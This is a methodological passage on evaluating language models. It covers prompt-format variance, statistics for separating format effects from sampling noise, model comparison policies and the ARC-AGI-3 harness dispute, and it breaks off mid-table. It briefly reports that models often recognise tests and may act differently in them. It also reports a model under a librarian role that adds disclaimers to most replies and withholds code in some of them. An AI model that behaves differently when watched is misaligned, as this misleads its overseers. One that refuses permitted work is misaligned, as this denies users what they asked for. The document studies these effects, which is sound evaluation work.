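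Models can often recognise tests and may act differently in them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

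### Roles and system prompts

Developers often put a role, such as "You are a senior software engineer", in the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before a conversation. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) summarises research that found roles have small and unpredictable effects on multiple-choice accuracy. Expert roles can help with some tasks but make models worse at recalling facts.

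A role that conflicts with the task can have a larger effect. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 12 programming tasks, with five runs per task and role. One role was a research librarian, described in several paragraphs that said nothing about how to handle coding requests. Opus passed an average of 92% of the test cases without a role and 67% as the librarian. GPT-5.5's average fell only from 97% to 95%.

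As the librarian, Opus added a disclaimer to 55 of its 60 replies, such as that it was not a software developer, and 12 replies contained no code. If those 12 scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 84%, so the replies without code accounted for roughly three quarters of the drop in score. Salomon and colleagues noticed this pattern only after running the experiment, and they tested just one unsuitable role. The result is still a clear example of low performance that is weak evidence about capability.

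A system prompt can also weaken an instruction that works well alone. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With only a short prompt setting out a method of reasoning, the model was right in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. When the same text was part of two longer prompts of the kind used in products, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other. A single question can't show how common the problem is, but the results do show that success with a short prompt does not guarantee success inside a product.

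### Misleading details and hints

The car-wash question became popular in February 2026 because so many models told the user to walk. A short distance normally favours walking, but it is irrelevant here because the user needs to bring the car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the distance for seven open models. Each model's preference for walking fell as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should matter. The need to bring the car only shifted this preference towards driving. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, usually gave the right answer, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even on short trips.

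A correct answer to the car-wash question is therefore weak evidence that a model noticed the need for the car. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions to separate the two explanations. In one version of each pair, an unstated practical constraint rules out the tempting choice. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint, for example by changing a couch to a lamp, and the tempting choice becomes correct. They then calculated:

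```
selectivity = P(C | constraint applies) − P(C | constraint removed)
```

Here C is the choice that satisfies the constraint. A model that always chooses C gets full marks on the first version but a selectivity of 0.

| | C when the constraint applies | C when it is removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
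| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models on the first version alone, but fourth on selectivity. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

They also added a clause to the questions in which the constraint applied. One version stated the relevant fact, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry. Another of similar length gave an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the couch's fabric. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect. The relevant clause raised the share of correct choices, compared with the irrelevant one, by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and by at most 7 points for seven of the other models. In this test, an extra detail did little harm unless it suggested an answer, as the distance to the car wash does.

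The form of a question can also give hints. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of their open-ended puzzles to limit the possible answers. One puzzle asks how a dog crossed a river without getting any fur wet. The new version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This is easier to grade, but it supplies two explanations that the solver previously had to think of, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

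### Controlling for context cues

The first safeguard is to ask each item as a plain question, without a genre label, role or story. If a model correctly answers the plain question about the cowboy but fails when the same question looks like a riddle, the wording is a likely cause, though repeated runs are needed to rule out chance. No framing is neutral, since even a bare list of multiple-choice questions looks like an exam, so it is best to choose one close to the intended use.

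The evaluator can then add matched items in which the cue suggests the wrong answer. For instance, a set introduced as trick questions should also include plain ones, with the two groups scored separately. Any prompt meant to fix a failure needs the same test. On an earlier question set, Li and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised the share of questions it answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the matched pairs, the same instruction reduced the model's selectivity by 0.04, because the model more often applied constraints that were absent.

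Before the test, someone who did not write the items should check the complete prompts for hints. A heading such as "Find the mistake" reveals that there is a mistake, and solved examples may give away the method if they all use the same trick. A deliberate hint needs its own test condition, just as an unfamiliar notation does.

The evaluator should also list the facts that each version gives the solver. If one version contains a fact that the other lacks, a difference in scores may come from that fact rather than the framing. When the experiment requires an extra clause in one version, adding an irrelevant clause of similar length to the other controls for the added text.

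An LLM judge also needs information that matches the version of the question it is grading. Li and colleagues gave one judge notes about the constraint even when it was grading questions from which they had removed the constraint. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it agreed on all 480 sampled replies with the program that extracted the models' choices.

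## Run several formats and estimate their effect

A score from a single format reflects both how well the model usually does and how well that format suits it. To separate the two, an evaluator can run several formats and treat them as a sample from a population of reasonable formats, just as the test items are a sample of possible questions. The evaluator can then estimate how the model would do across the whole population, including untested formats.

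The estimated effect of format depends on which formats are included. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all variants of a prompt to keep the same task, item content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. One of five prompts for MMLU broke this rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ended before they reached an answer. With the other four prompts, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average score. Keeping the fifth prompt and counting its unfinished replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

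Excluding the fifth prompt was reasonable because it mostly measured a failure of the answer format. But an evaluator who drops low-scoring formats after seeing the results can make almost any model look stable. Evaluators should therefore write down what counts as a reasonable format before they run the test.

### What to report

Suppose a model scores 58, 62, 66, 70 and 74% with five formats. The table shows four ways to summarise these scores.

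| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66% | How well does the model do with a typical reasonable format? |
| Standard deviation | 6.3 points | How far from the mean is the score with one randomly chosen format likely to be? |
| Spread | 16 points | How far apart are the best and worst formats tried? |
| Worst case | 58% | How badly might someone fare who happens to use a poor format? |

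The mean and standard deviation describe the population of formats, and trying more formats makes their estimates more precise without systematically raising or lowering them. But the spread grows and the worst case gets worse as the evaluator tries more formats. The table below shows how the expected spread grows if the scores follow a normal distribution. Its last column assumes that format has no effect and that the model's true accuracy is 66%, so the whole spread comes from running each format on its own 200 items.

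| Formats tried | Expected spread, in standard deviations | Expected spread from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 3.1 | 10 points |
| 20 | 3.7 | 13 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 17 points |

Sclar and colleagues observed this growth in practice, estimating that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of their tasks. Spreads from studies that used different numbers of formats are therefore not directly comparable. Karmakar and Chatterjee used four prompts and Su and colleagues used 30 separating characters, so a model with the same standard deviation in both studies would show about twice the spread in the second. Real scores can also fail to follow a normal distribution. GPT-4o's spread in Su and colleagues' tests was more than five standard deviations, largely because of a single odd character.

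Quantiles are more stable than the worst case. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests reading the median as typical performance, the 5% quantile as the result for a novice prompt writer, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. These readings assume that novices and experts choose from the same formats as the evaluator, which is doubtful when the formats are generated automatically.

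An evaluator can also count the items that a model gets right with every format and those it gets right with at least one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting "reliable capability" and "latent capability" alongside the average accuracy over paraphrases. The count of items right with at least one format needs a correction for guessing, because a model that guesses independently among four options would get 76% of the items right at least once in five attempts.

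### Separating the format effect from sampling noise

The five scores would differ somewhat even if the formats had no effect, because each format was run on a different random set of 200 items. For a score p on n items, the variance from sampling is p(1 − p)/n. At 66% this is 0.66 × 0.34 / 200, or about 11 when scores are in percentage points. The observed variance of the five scores is 40, which leaves 29 for the formats:

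```
observed variance  =  format variance  +  sampling variance
       40          =        29         +         11
```

The standard deviation due to format is therefore √29, or about 5.4 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual estimate is zero, meaning the test detected no format effect beyond the noise.

The mean of the five scores has a standard error of √(40/5), or about 2.8 points. If the evaluator had used the same 1,000 calls on one randomly chosen format, the sampling variance would have fallen to about 2.2, but the format variance of 29 would have remained. That format's score would then estimate the population mean with a standard error of √(29 + 2.2), or about 5.6 points, and adding more items could not reduce the error below about 5.4.

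Five formats are still a small sample. The 95% interval for the mean runs from about 58% to 74%, because with so few formats it extends 2.8 standard errors on each side of the mean instead of the usual 2. The interval for the format standard deviation runs from roughly 2 to 18 points. Sampling noise alone would produce such a large variance less than 1% of the time, so there is good evidence that the format matters, but the size of its effect is still very uncertain.

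The calculation changes if all five formats use the same 200 items. An unusually hard set of items then lowers all five scores together. This makes the formats easier to compare, but averaging over formats cannot remove the shared error. Suppose that differences in difficulty between items account for three quarters of the variation in individual answers. The noise in the comparison between formats falls from 11 to about 3, so subtracting 11 would remove too much. The format variance is now about 37, which gives a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The standard error of the mean rises to about 4.1 points, but √(40/5) still gives 2.8 because it leaves out the shared error.

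The reported standard error should include the extra uncertainty if the claim is about a larger domain that the 200 items represent, such as grade-school mathematics, but not if it is only about the model's score on those items. Messing notes that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also distinguish accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy beyond it in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

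### How many formats are enough

An evaluator with 1,000 different items needs to run each only once, in a randomly assigned format, so trying more formats takes no additional calls. The next table uses the variances from the worked example.

| Formats | Items per format | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1.9 points |
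| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |

Most of the benefit of running several formats comes from the first few. Testing 100 formats on ten items each gives a precise mean across formats, but ten items are far too few to estimate how well a model does with any one format.

There is no number of formats that suits every test. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, proposed a method for estimating how many rewordings a particular evaluation needs. It treats the score as a random quantity that varies over prompts with the same meaning. Lior and colleagues applied it to five leading models of the time and found that even the best were sensitive to wording. For a test that runs each format on its own items, a simple version of the calculation is:

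```
formats needed = (format variance + sampling variance) / (target standard error)²
```

In the worked example, with 200 items per format, a standard error of 2 points requires 10 formats (40/4), and a standard error of 1 point requires 40.

More recent work considers how to divide calls among formats, items and other parts of the test. Messing recommends a small pilot run that varies all of them, followed by a projection of the error under different designs. The method estimates a variance for each source and divides it by the number of levels over which the test averages. Leaving out judges and temperature, the variance of the mean for N shared items, V formats and R repeated runs is:

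```
item/N + format/V + (item × format)/(N × V) + repeat/(N × V × R)
```

The first term shrinks only with more items, and the second only with more formats. The third term is the variance from formats that help on some items and hurt on others. It shrinks quickly because it is divided by both the number of items and the number of formats.

Messing tested this approach by simulating evaluations with 200 MMLU items. Prompt wording mattered little there, so the best plan was to use all the items before adding prompts. Using only one prompt stopped reducing error once the items ran out, and at larger budgets the error was about twice that of the best plan. Running each item three times with the same prompt was worse, with an error 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the best plan at every budget.

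The main source of uncertainty may be something other than the prompt. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark with LLM judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one of each. A much larger design cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

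Ignoring these sources can make an interval less reliable as data is added. Messing also used LLM judges to score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With one judge and one prompt, 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the additional matches narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and prompt, which differed from the average.

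### Repeating the same prompt

If a model's answer changes when the format changes, one run per format cannot show whether the format or chance caused the difference, so the evaluator also has to run each prompt more than once.

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, Wharton School, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times on every GPQA Diamond question under each of several prompts. Changing the start of the prompt from "Please answer the following question" to "I order you to answer the following question" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points. GPT-4o did better with the polite version on some questions and with the command on others, and the differences balanced out over the whole set.

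Meincke and colleagues picked out the ten largest differences in each direction and did not correct their significance tests for the number of questions. Chance would produce some sizeable differences among so many comparisons, but it cannot plausibly explain one of 60 points, because with 100 runs of each version the standard error of a difference on one question is at most about 7 points. The experiment shows real effects on individual questions and almost no effect on the average. One run per prompt would not have been enough to tell these real effects from chance variation.

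Meincke and colleagues also varied how many of the 100 runs had to be correct for a question to count as solved. They report that GPT-4o did no better than random guessing when all 100 had to be correct. This comparison is misleading if it uses the 25% that guessing earns in one attempt, because a guesser would almost never be right 100 times in a row. A model that answers each question correctly 99% of the time would pass this test on only 37% of questions. The strict rule suits applications where any error is unacceptable, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can solve the problem.

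These runs used a temperature of 0, at which the model should always choose its most likely token. Answers can still vary because of the hardware and software that run the model. Messing cites research in which this variation alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine points. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures random variation with ten runs of one prompt and sensitivity to wording with single runs of 30 prompts at temperature 0, so its measure of sensitivity to wording may include some random variation. Repeating every format at the temperature used in practice avoids this problem, and two or three runs of each may be enough when there are many items. The same paper usefully treats a model's random variation as undefined instead of zero if the model gives fewer than two valid answers, so constant refusal does not look like perfect consistency.

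Published estimates of the share of variance due to prompts differ widely, partly because they measure different things. According to Messing, *Brittlebench* (2026) attributes about half of the variation in performance to changes that preserve meaning, whereas Messing found 2.7% on MMLU. *Brittlebench* analyses individual answers and estimates the effect of rewording within each item, so a prompt that helps on half the items and hurts on the other half counts as a large effect. Messing analyses average scores, in which these gains and losses mostly cancel. The tests also used different changes and models, and *Brittlebench* calls its own estimate an upper bound. Because a share of variance depends on everything else in the total, a standard deviation in percentage points is easier to interpret.

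Repeated runs usually add little precision to an average over many items. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variance in results. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, which would include changes in individual answers from run to run.

More repetition is worthwhile for a short benchmark or a claim about one question. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data science prompt about 100 times. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) calculates the number of runs from a pilot. If scores from whole runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, a 90% confidence interval of ±1 point requires (1.645 × 4 / 1)², or about 44 runs. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends continuing until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out. The decision to stop must not depend on the score itself, because stopping when the score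 looks good would bias the estimate.

None of these repetitions reduces the format variance, so an interval based only on reruns understates the uncertainty. Messing showed this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks. The published intervals, which reflect reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also counted variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

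### Searching for the best and worst formats

When the worst case matters, running every format on every item can take too many model calls: 320 formats and 1,000 items require 320,000. Sclar and colleagues reduced this number with FormatSpread, an algorithm that uses most of its calls on the formats that still seem likely to be the best or the worst.

It uses a method called Thompson sampling, which represents the uncertainty about each format's accuracy as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. With no prior information, a format that got 14 of 20 items right has the distribution Beta(15, 7), centred on about 68%. The curve narrows as results accumulate. The search for the best format repeats these steps:

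1. Draw a random accuracy from each format's distribution.
2. Choose the format with the highest draw.
3. Run this format on 20 items it has not yet seen.
4. Add the right and wrong answers to its distribution.

A format with a high score often gets the highest draw, but one with an uncertain score sometimes does too, so the algorithm keeps testing formats that may have scored low by chance. After using half the budget, it searches for the worst format in the same way by choosing the lowest draw, starting with all the results from the first search.

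With 51,200 calls, Thompson sampling chose formats whose spread was within 1 point of the true spread among all 320. Dividing the calls equally among the formats came within 4 points. Another standard search method, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each format's score, came only within 11. For GPT-3.5, the search used somewhat fewer calls and cost less than 10 dollars per task on average.

To check the methods, Sclar and colleagues ran the chosen formats on all the data. An evaluator should likewise retest the best and worst formats on new items, because a format can rank highest or lowest partly by luck. The search also gives poor estimates of the mean and standard deviation, because formats in the middle receive few calls and the number each one gets depends on its earlier results.

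### Estimating the full distribution from few calls

PromptEval, the method developed by Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the scores of all the formats in a given set, even though each format sees only some of the items. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who answered different questions. Each format i has a value θ_i for how much it helps, and each item j has a difficulty β_j:

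```
P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))
```

The evaluator first chooses pairs of formats and items so that every format gets about the same number of items and every item appears with about the same number of formats. The method then estimates θ and β from the answers and predicts the probability of success for every pair that was not run. A format's estimated score combines the two:

```
score(format) = (correct answers observed + sum of predicted probabilities) / number of items
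```

If a format happened to get mostly hard items, the statistical model adjusts for this, but a simple average of the format's few answers would not. Better versions also use features of the prompt, such as its line breaks or a numerical summary of its meaning, so results for one format help estimate results for similar ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks for which they had results for every format. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the quantiles for 100 templates using as many calls as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations. Across the benchmarks, 200 calls were often enough to estimate the median. Estimating the 5% and 95% quantiles took more calls, so the method saves the fewest calls when the evaluator wants to know about rare, very bad formats.

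Sadrieh's templates often helped with some items and hurt with others, whereas the simplest statistical model assumes that a helpful format makes every item easier. PromptEval can still estimate average scores well because many of these differences cancel, but its predictions for single items are less reliable. The level of averaging also matters. In PromptEval's data on 15 open models, the spread over 100 templates was fairly small on MMLU as a whole but averaged around 10 points within a single subject for most models.

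### Mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* estimates several sources of variation at once. It works with individual right and wrong answers and is useful when the data are uneven, for example because some formats saw more items than others. Its *fixed effects* are factors whose influence the evaluator wants to estimate, such as whether reasoning is on. Its *random effects* are factors whose levels are a sample from a larger population, such as items or formats, and for these the model estimates how much they vary. A model for a format test could be:

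```
log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + reasoning on or off
                               + item + format + (item × format)
```

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Using them keeps predictions between 0 and 100% and makes the same effect change the score less when a model is already nearly perfect.

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) used such a model to study how well mathematical ability carries over between languages. They translated 100 grade-school word problems into 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each by changing names and numbers. The fixed effects included the size of the language model and the amount of web text in the language. The random effects included the problem, the language, the language model, its family, and the combination of language and language model. The random effect for the problem helps separate a problem's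 difficulty from the effect of the language, and the one for family keeps related language models from counting as fully independent evidence.

An increase of one standard deviation in the log of the amount of web text raised the log-odds by 0.77, which would take a score from 50% to 68%, or from 90% to 95%. The language features explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to a combination of language and model. They therefore predicted a language's average difficulty much better than which model would struggle with it. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where the analysis implied 75%.

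The study used only one prompt wording per language, so it did not estimate format effects. The models had to put the answer in a box, and Enevoldsen and colleagues counted replies without a readable answer as wrong. Compliance ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi, so some of the apparent difference in mathematical ability may be a difference in following this instruction. A mixed-effects model cannot separate the two unless the data include more than one answer format or a separate record of unreadable replies.

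In the same study, one model's score in one language had a standard error of 2.29 points with 100 problems. Halving that error would take 400 problems. Generating more versions of the existing 100 would reduce it only a little.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian version of these models and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its main advantage is *partial pooling*, which moves each estimate towards its group's average and moves noisier estimates further. In the worked example, format differences account for 29 of the observed variance of 40, or 72%, so a simple form of pooling keeps 72% of each format's distance from the mean. The best format's estimate falls from 74% to about 72%, and the worst one's rises from 58% to about 60%.

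Bayesian models also require a prior, an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the data. With only five formats, the prior can strongly influence the estimated format variance, so the evaluator should check whether another sensible prior changes the conclusion. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether the statistical model fits properly takes considerable work. Their *HiBayES* software reads logs from Inspect, an open-source harness, which reduces the programming, but these checks are still necessary. For a balanced test of one language model, with the same number of separate items for each format, the subtraction in the worked example is easier to verify and usually sufficient.

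## Compare models that do best with different formats

Two models may do best with different formats, so the winner of a comparison can depend on how the evaluator combines scores across formats. The table gives invented scores, in percent, for two models that answered the same items in five formats, with enough items to make sampling noise negligible.

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Format 5 | Mean | Best |
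|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 72 | 71 | 69 | 73 | 71 | 73 |
| Model Y | 78 | 60 | 66 | 76 | 65 | 69 | 78 |

Model X scores highest with three of the formats and on average, but model Y has the highest single score. Both rankings are correct because one compares the models' average scores across formats and the other compares their best scores with any format.

### Three comparison policies

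The simplest policy is to give every model the same format. This takes little work, is easy to check, and gives no model more tuning than another. The result shows how the models compare when they all receive that exact prompt. But a format can suit one model better than another. Y, for example, wins by 8 points with format 1 and loses by 12 with format 2.

A defect in a shared format can also help some models more than others. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that option A was correct for all 500 items selected from their copy of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This rewarded any bias towards A. After they shuffled the options, always choosing A scored only 23.8%.

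Averaging over many formats makes the result depend less on any one format. It suits claims about how models perform for people who write a reasonable prompt and never tune it. But the average depends on which formats are included, and a model can rank lower because of a layout that none of its users would choose. Averaging also requires more test runs. The differences between X and Y in the five formats are −8, 12, 5, −7 and 8 points, with a mean of 2 and a standard error of about 4. The 95% interval runs from about −9 to 13, so these five formats provide no real evidence that X would lead across a wider population of formats.

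Testing each model in its best format comes closest to comparing capabilities. It also suits a company that will spend weeks improving its prompt. However, the result depends on how hard the evaluator searched for good formats, and it hides how sensitive a model is to format, since Y reaches 78% only for users who find format 1. *DSPy* (2023), which introduced a framework for building and automatically tuning prompts, proposes comparing models on GSM8K using a stated program and tuning strategy. That makes the comparison reproducible, but the score then measures the model and the tuning together.

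### How often the order changes

Sclar and colleagues measured how often a change of format reverses the order of two models. When one model led by at least 2 percentage points on a task, they checked how often the other led by at least 2 points with a different format. The probability of a reversal was 0.141 for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, even though the larger model has more than five times as many parameters. It was 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

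When a change of format reversed which of the two LLaMA-2 models led, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items in 76% of cases. The figure for the other pair was 47%. The significance tests were still valid, because they estimate only whether a lead would hold on new items in the same format.

These probabilities apply to one task and one pair of formats. A leaderboard that averages over many tasks would probably change less. The models are also old, and the study used log-likelihood scoring, whereas Hua and colleagues found much more stable rankings with an LLM judge. Still, Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance with one model correlated only weakly with its performance with another, which is a reason to expect some reversals.

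*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models using five prompting methods. The baseline was a fixed prompt from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, with no solved examples or request for reasoning. The other four methods used DSPy. One put the same instruction into DSPy's layout, and another also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The last two searched automatically for good solved examples, and one, MIPROv2, also searched for better instructions.

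The ranking of the six models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best method. The table shows accuracy in percent for four pairs of models.

| Benchmark | Models | HELM baseline | Best method for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0, 81.1 | 84.2, 90.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1, 76.3 | 78.4, 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 4B | 64.7, 44.9 | 68.5, 68.6 |
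| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0, 21.0 | 34.7, 35.3 |

Most of these scores have 95% intervals of 2 to 3 points on either side, so the last two rows end in ties. The size of the gaps is therefore more informative than the number of changes in rank, which gives too much weight to tiny leads. Claude made up 13 points on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, and the small Qwen model made up almost 20 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

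Much of this came from reasoning rather than layout. o3 Mini reasons before it replies, while the other models had to be prompted to reason. Across all models and benchmarks, average accuracy was 60.5% with the baseline prompt, 61.4% with DSPy's layout and 66.2% with a request for reasoning. The automatic searches added almost nothing to the 66.2%. A shared prompt that forbids reasoning or doesn't ask for it therefore favours models that reason without being asked.

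Layout alone still mattered in some cases. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA, Llama 3.3 rose from 40.4% to 55.8% when the same instruction appeared in DSPy's layout, while GPT-4o fell from 45.5% to 41.7%, so Llama went from 5 points behind to 14 points ahead. Llama's gain is so large that some of it may have come from the scoring program being able to parse more of its replies.

The ranking of Manik and Wang's newer set of seven open models also changed with the prompt. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the highest score overall, 77.6%, with a plain question. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored nearly as high, 75.8%, but with solved examples that included the reasoning.

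### Preferences that models share

Some format preferences are common to nearly all models. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using log-likelihood scoring both by option letter and by full option text. Only the letter format listed the options in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy for five of the benchmarks.

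| Benchmark | Option letters (%) | Full option texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, which resembles what a language model does in training. Its items have four options, so an average of 34.4% with letters is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A ranking based on those scores would mostly reflect how well each model links letters to options. Many MMLU exam questions, by contrast, require choosing the best of several options. A model that sees only one option at a time lacks information it needs for those questions, so the two formats pose different problems.

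Averages over 22 models do not show how often individual models changed rank. But the models consistently did better in certain formats, which suggests an easy way to improve the shared-format policy. Testers could choose the broad format separately for each benchmark and then use it for every model. Adding solved examples only partly makes up for a poor choice of format. Examples helped most in the less suitable format, but even with ten of them, models often scored lower than they did in the better format with none.

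This fits with the weak correlations that Sclar and colleagues found, because they varied separators, capitals and numbering. Choosing between letters and full texts changes what any model has to do, while the effect of a separator seems to depend more on the particular model.

### The bias from picking the best format

If an evaluator tries several formats and reports the highest score, that score is too high on average. Suppose ten formats make no difference at all, the model's true accuracy is 66%, and each format runs on its own 200 items. The sampling formula from the previous section then gives each score a standard deviation of 3.35 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

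```
expected best score = 66 + 1.54 × 3.35 ≈ 71%
```

The best format looks 5 points better than the others but is no better. This bias would be 3.9 points with 5 formats and 6.3 with 20. A developer who tried 20 formats on its own model and 5 on an equally good competitor would therefore give its own model a lead of about 2.4 points. Running all the formats on the same items reduces the bias, because the scores then share some of their noise.

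Even when both models are tested on ten formats, luck can raise their best scores by different amounts. In the previous section's worked example, the variance was 29 for the formats and 11 for sampling. For a model with ten such formats, real differences help determine which format scores highest, so luck adds only 1.54 × 11 / √40, or about 2.7 points, to the best score. A model that is insensitive to format would gain about 5 points from luck, so the comparison would be biased in its favour by more than 2 points.

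To keep luck during the search from inflating the reported score, researchers can choose the format on one set of items and score it once on another, though they may still choose a poor format. Aali and colleagues did this for the automatic searches, which never used the test items. However, they appear to have picked the best of the five methods for each model by its test score. If the methods did not really differ, picking the best one could raise the score of a model at 78% by as much as about 1.5 points on the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. That is too little to explain Qwen's gain, but not much less than Claude's final 2.2-point lead over o3 Mini.

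Lee, Jung and colleagues trained a classifier to choose the format for each item. They describe its inputs as the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If this means the correct answer, the classifier uses information that should be unavailable during testing, which could account for some of the reported improvement.

Equal tuning effort means giving each model the same number of candidate formats and calls, the same development items, and similar attention from people. Even then, a tuning method can fail on one model. MIPROv2 reduced Llama 3.3's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%, while giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet its best result. MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation items on this benchmark, although it is meant for at least 200. With 35 items, a score near 66% has a standard error of 8 points. Keeping the original prompt among the candidates gives the evaluator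 a chance to reject a harmful change.

### The ARC-AGI-3 harness gap

In 2026, the same problem arose on a larger scale in a dispute about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Models play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

ARC Prize at first gave all models the same system prompt and allowed no custom harness, because it wanted to measure the model and not the skill of the people who built its harness. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a test that supports this concern. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

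But the shared harness also affected how much earlier information was available to models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had access to its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but its explanation is plausible and neither setting is specific to the games.

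ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

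In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra from two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's context management, which for Astra keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table gives the scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

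| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
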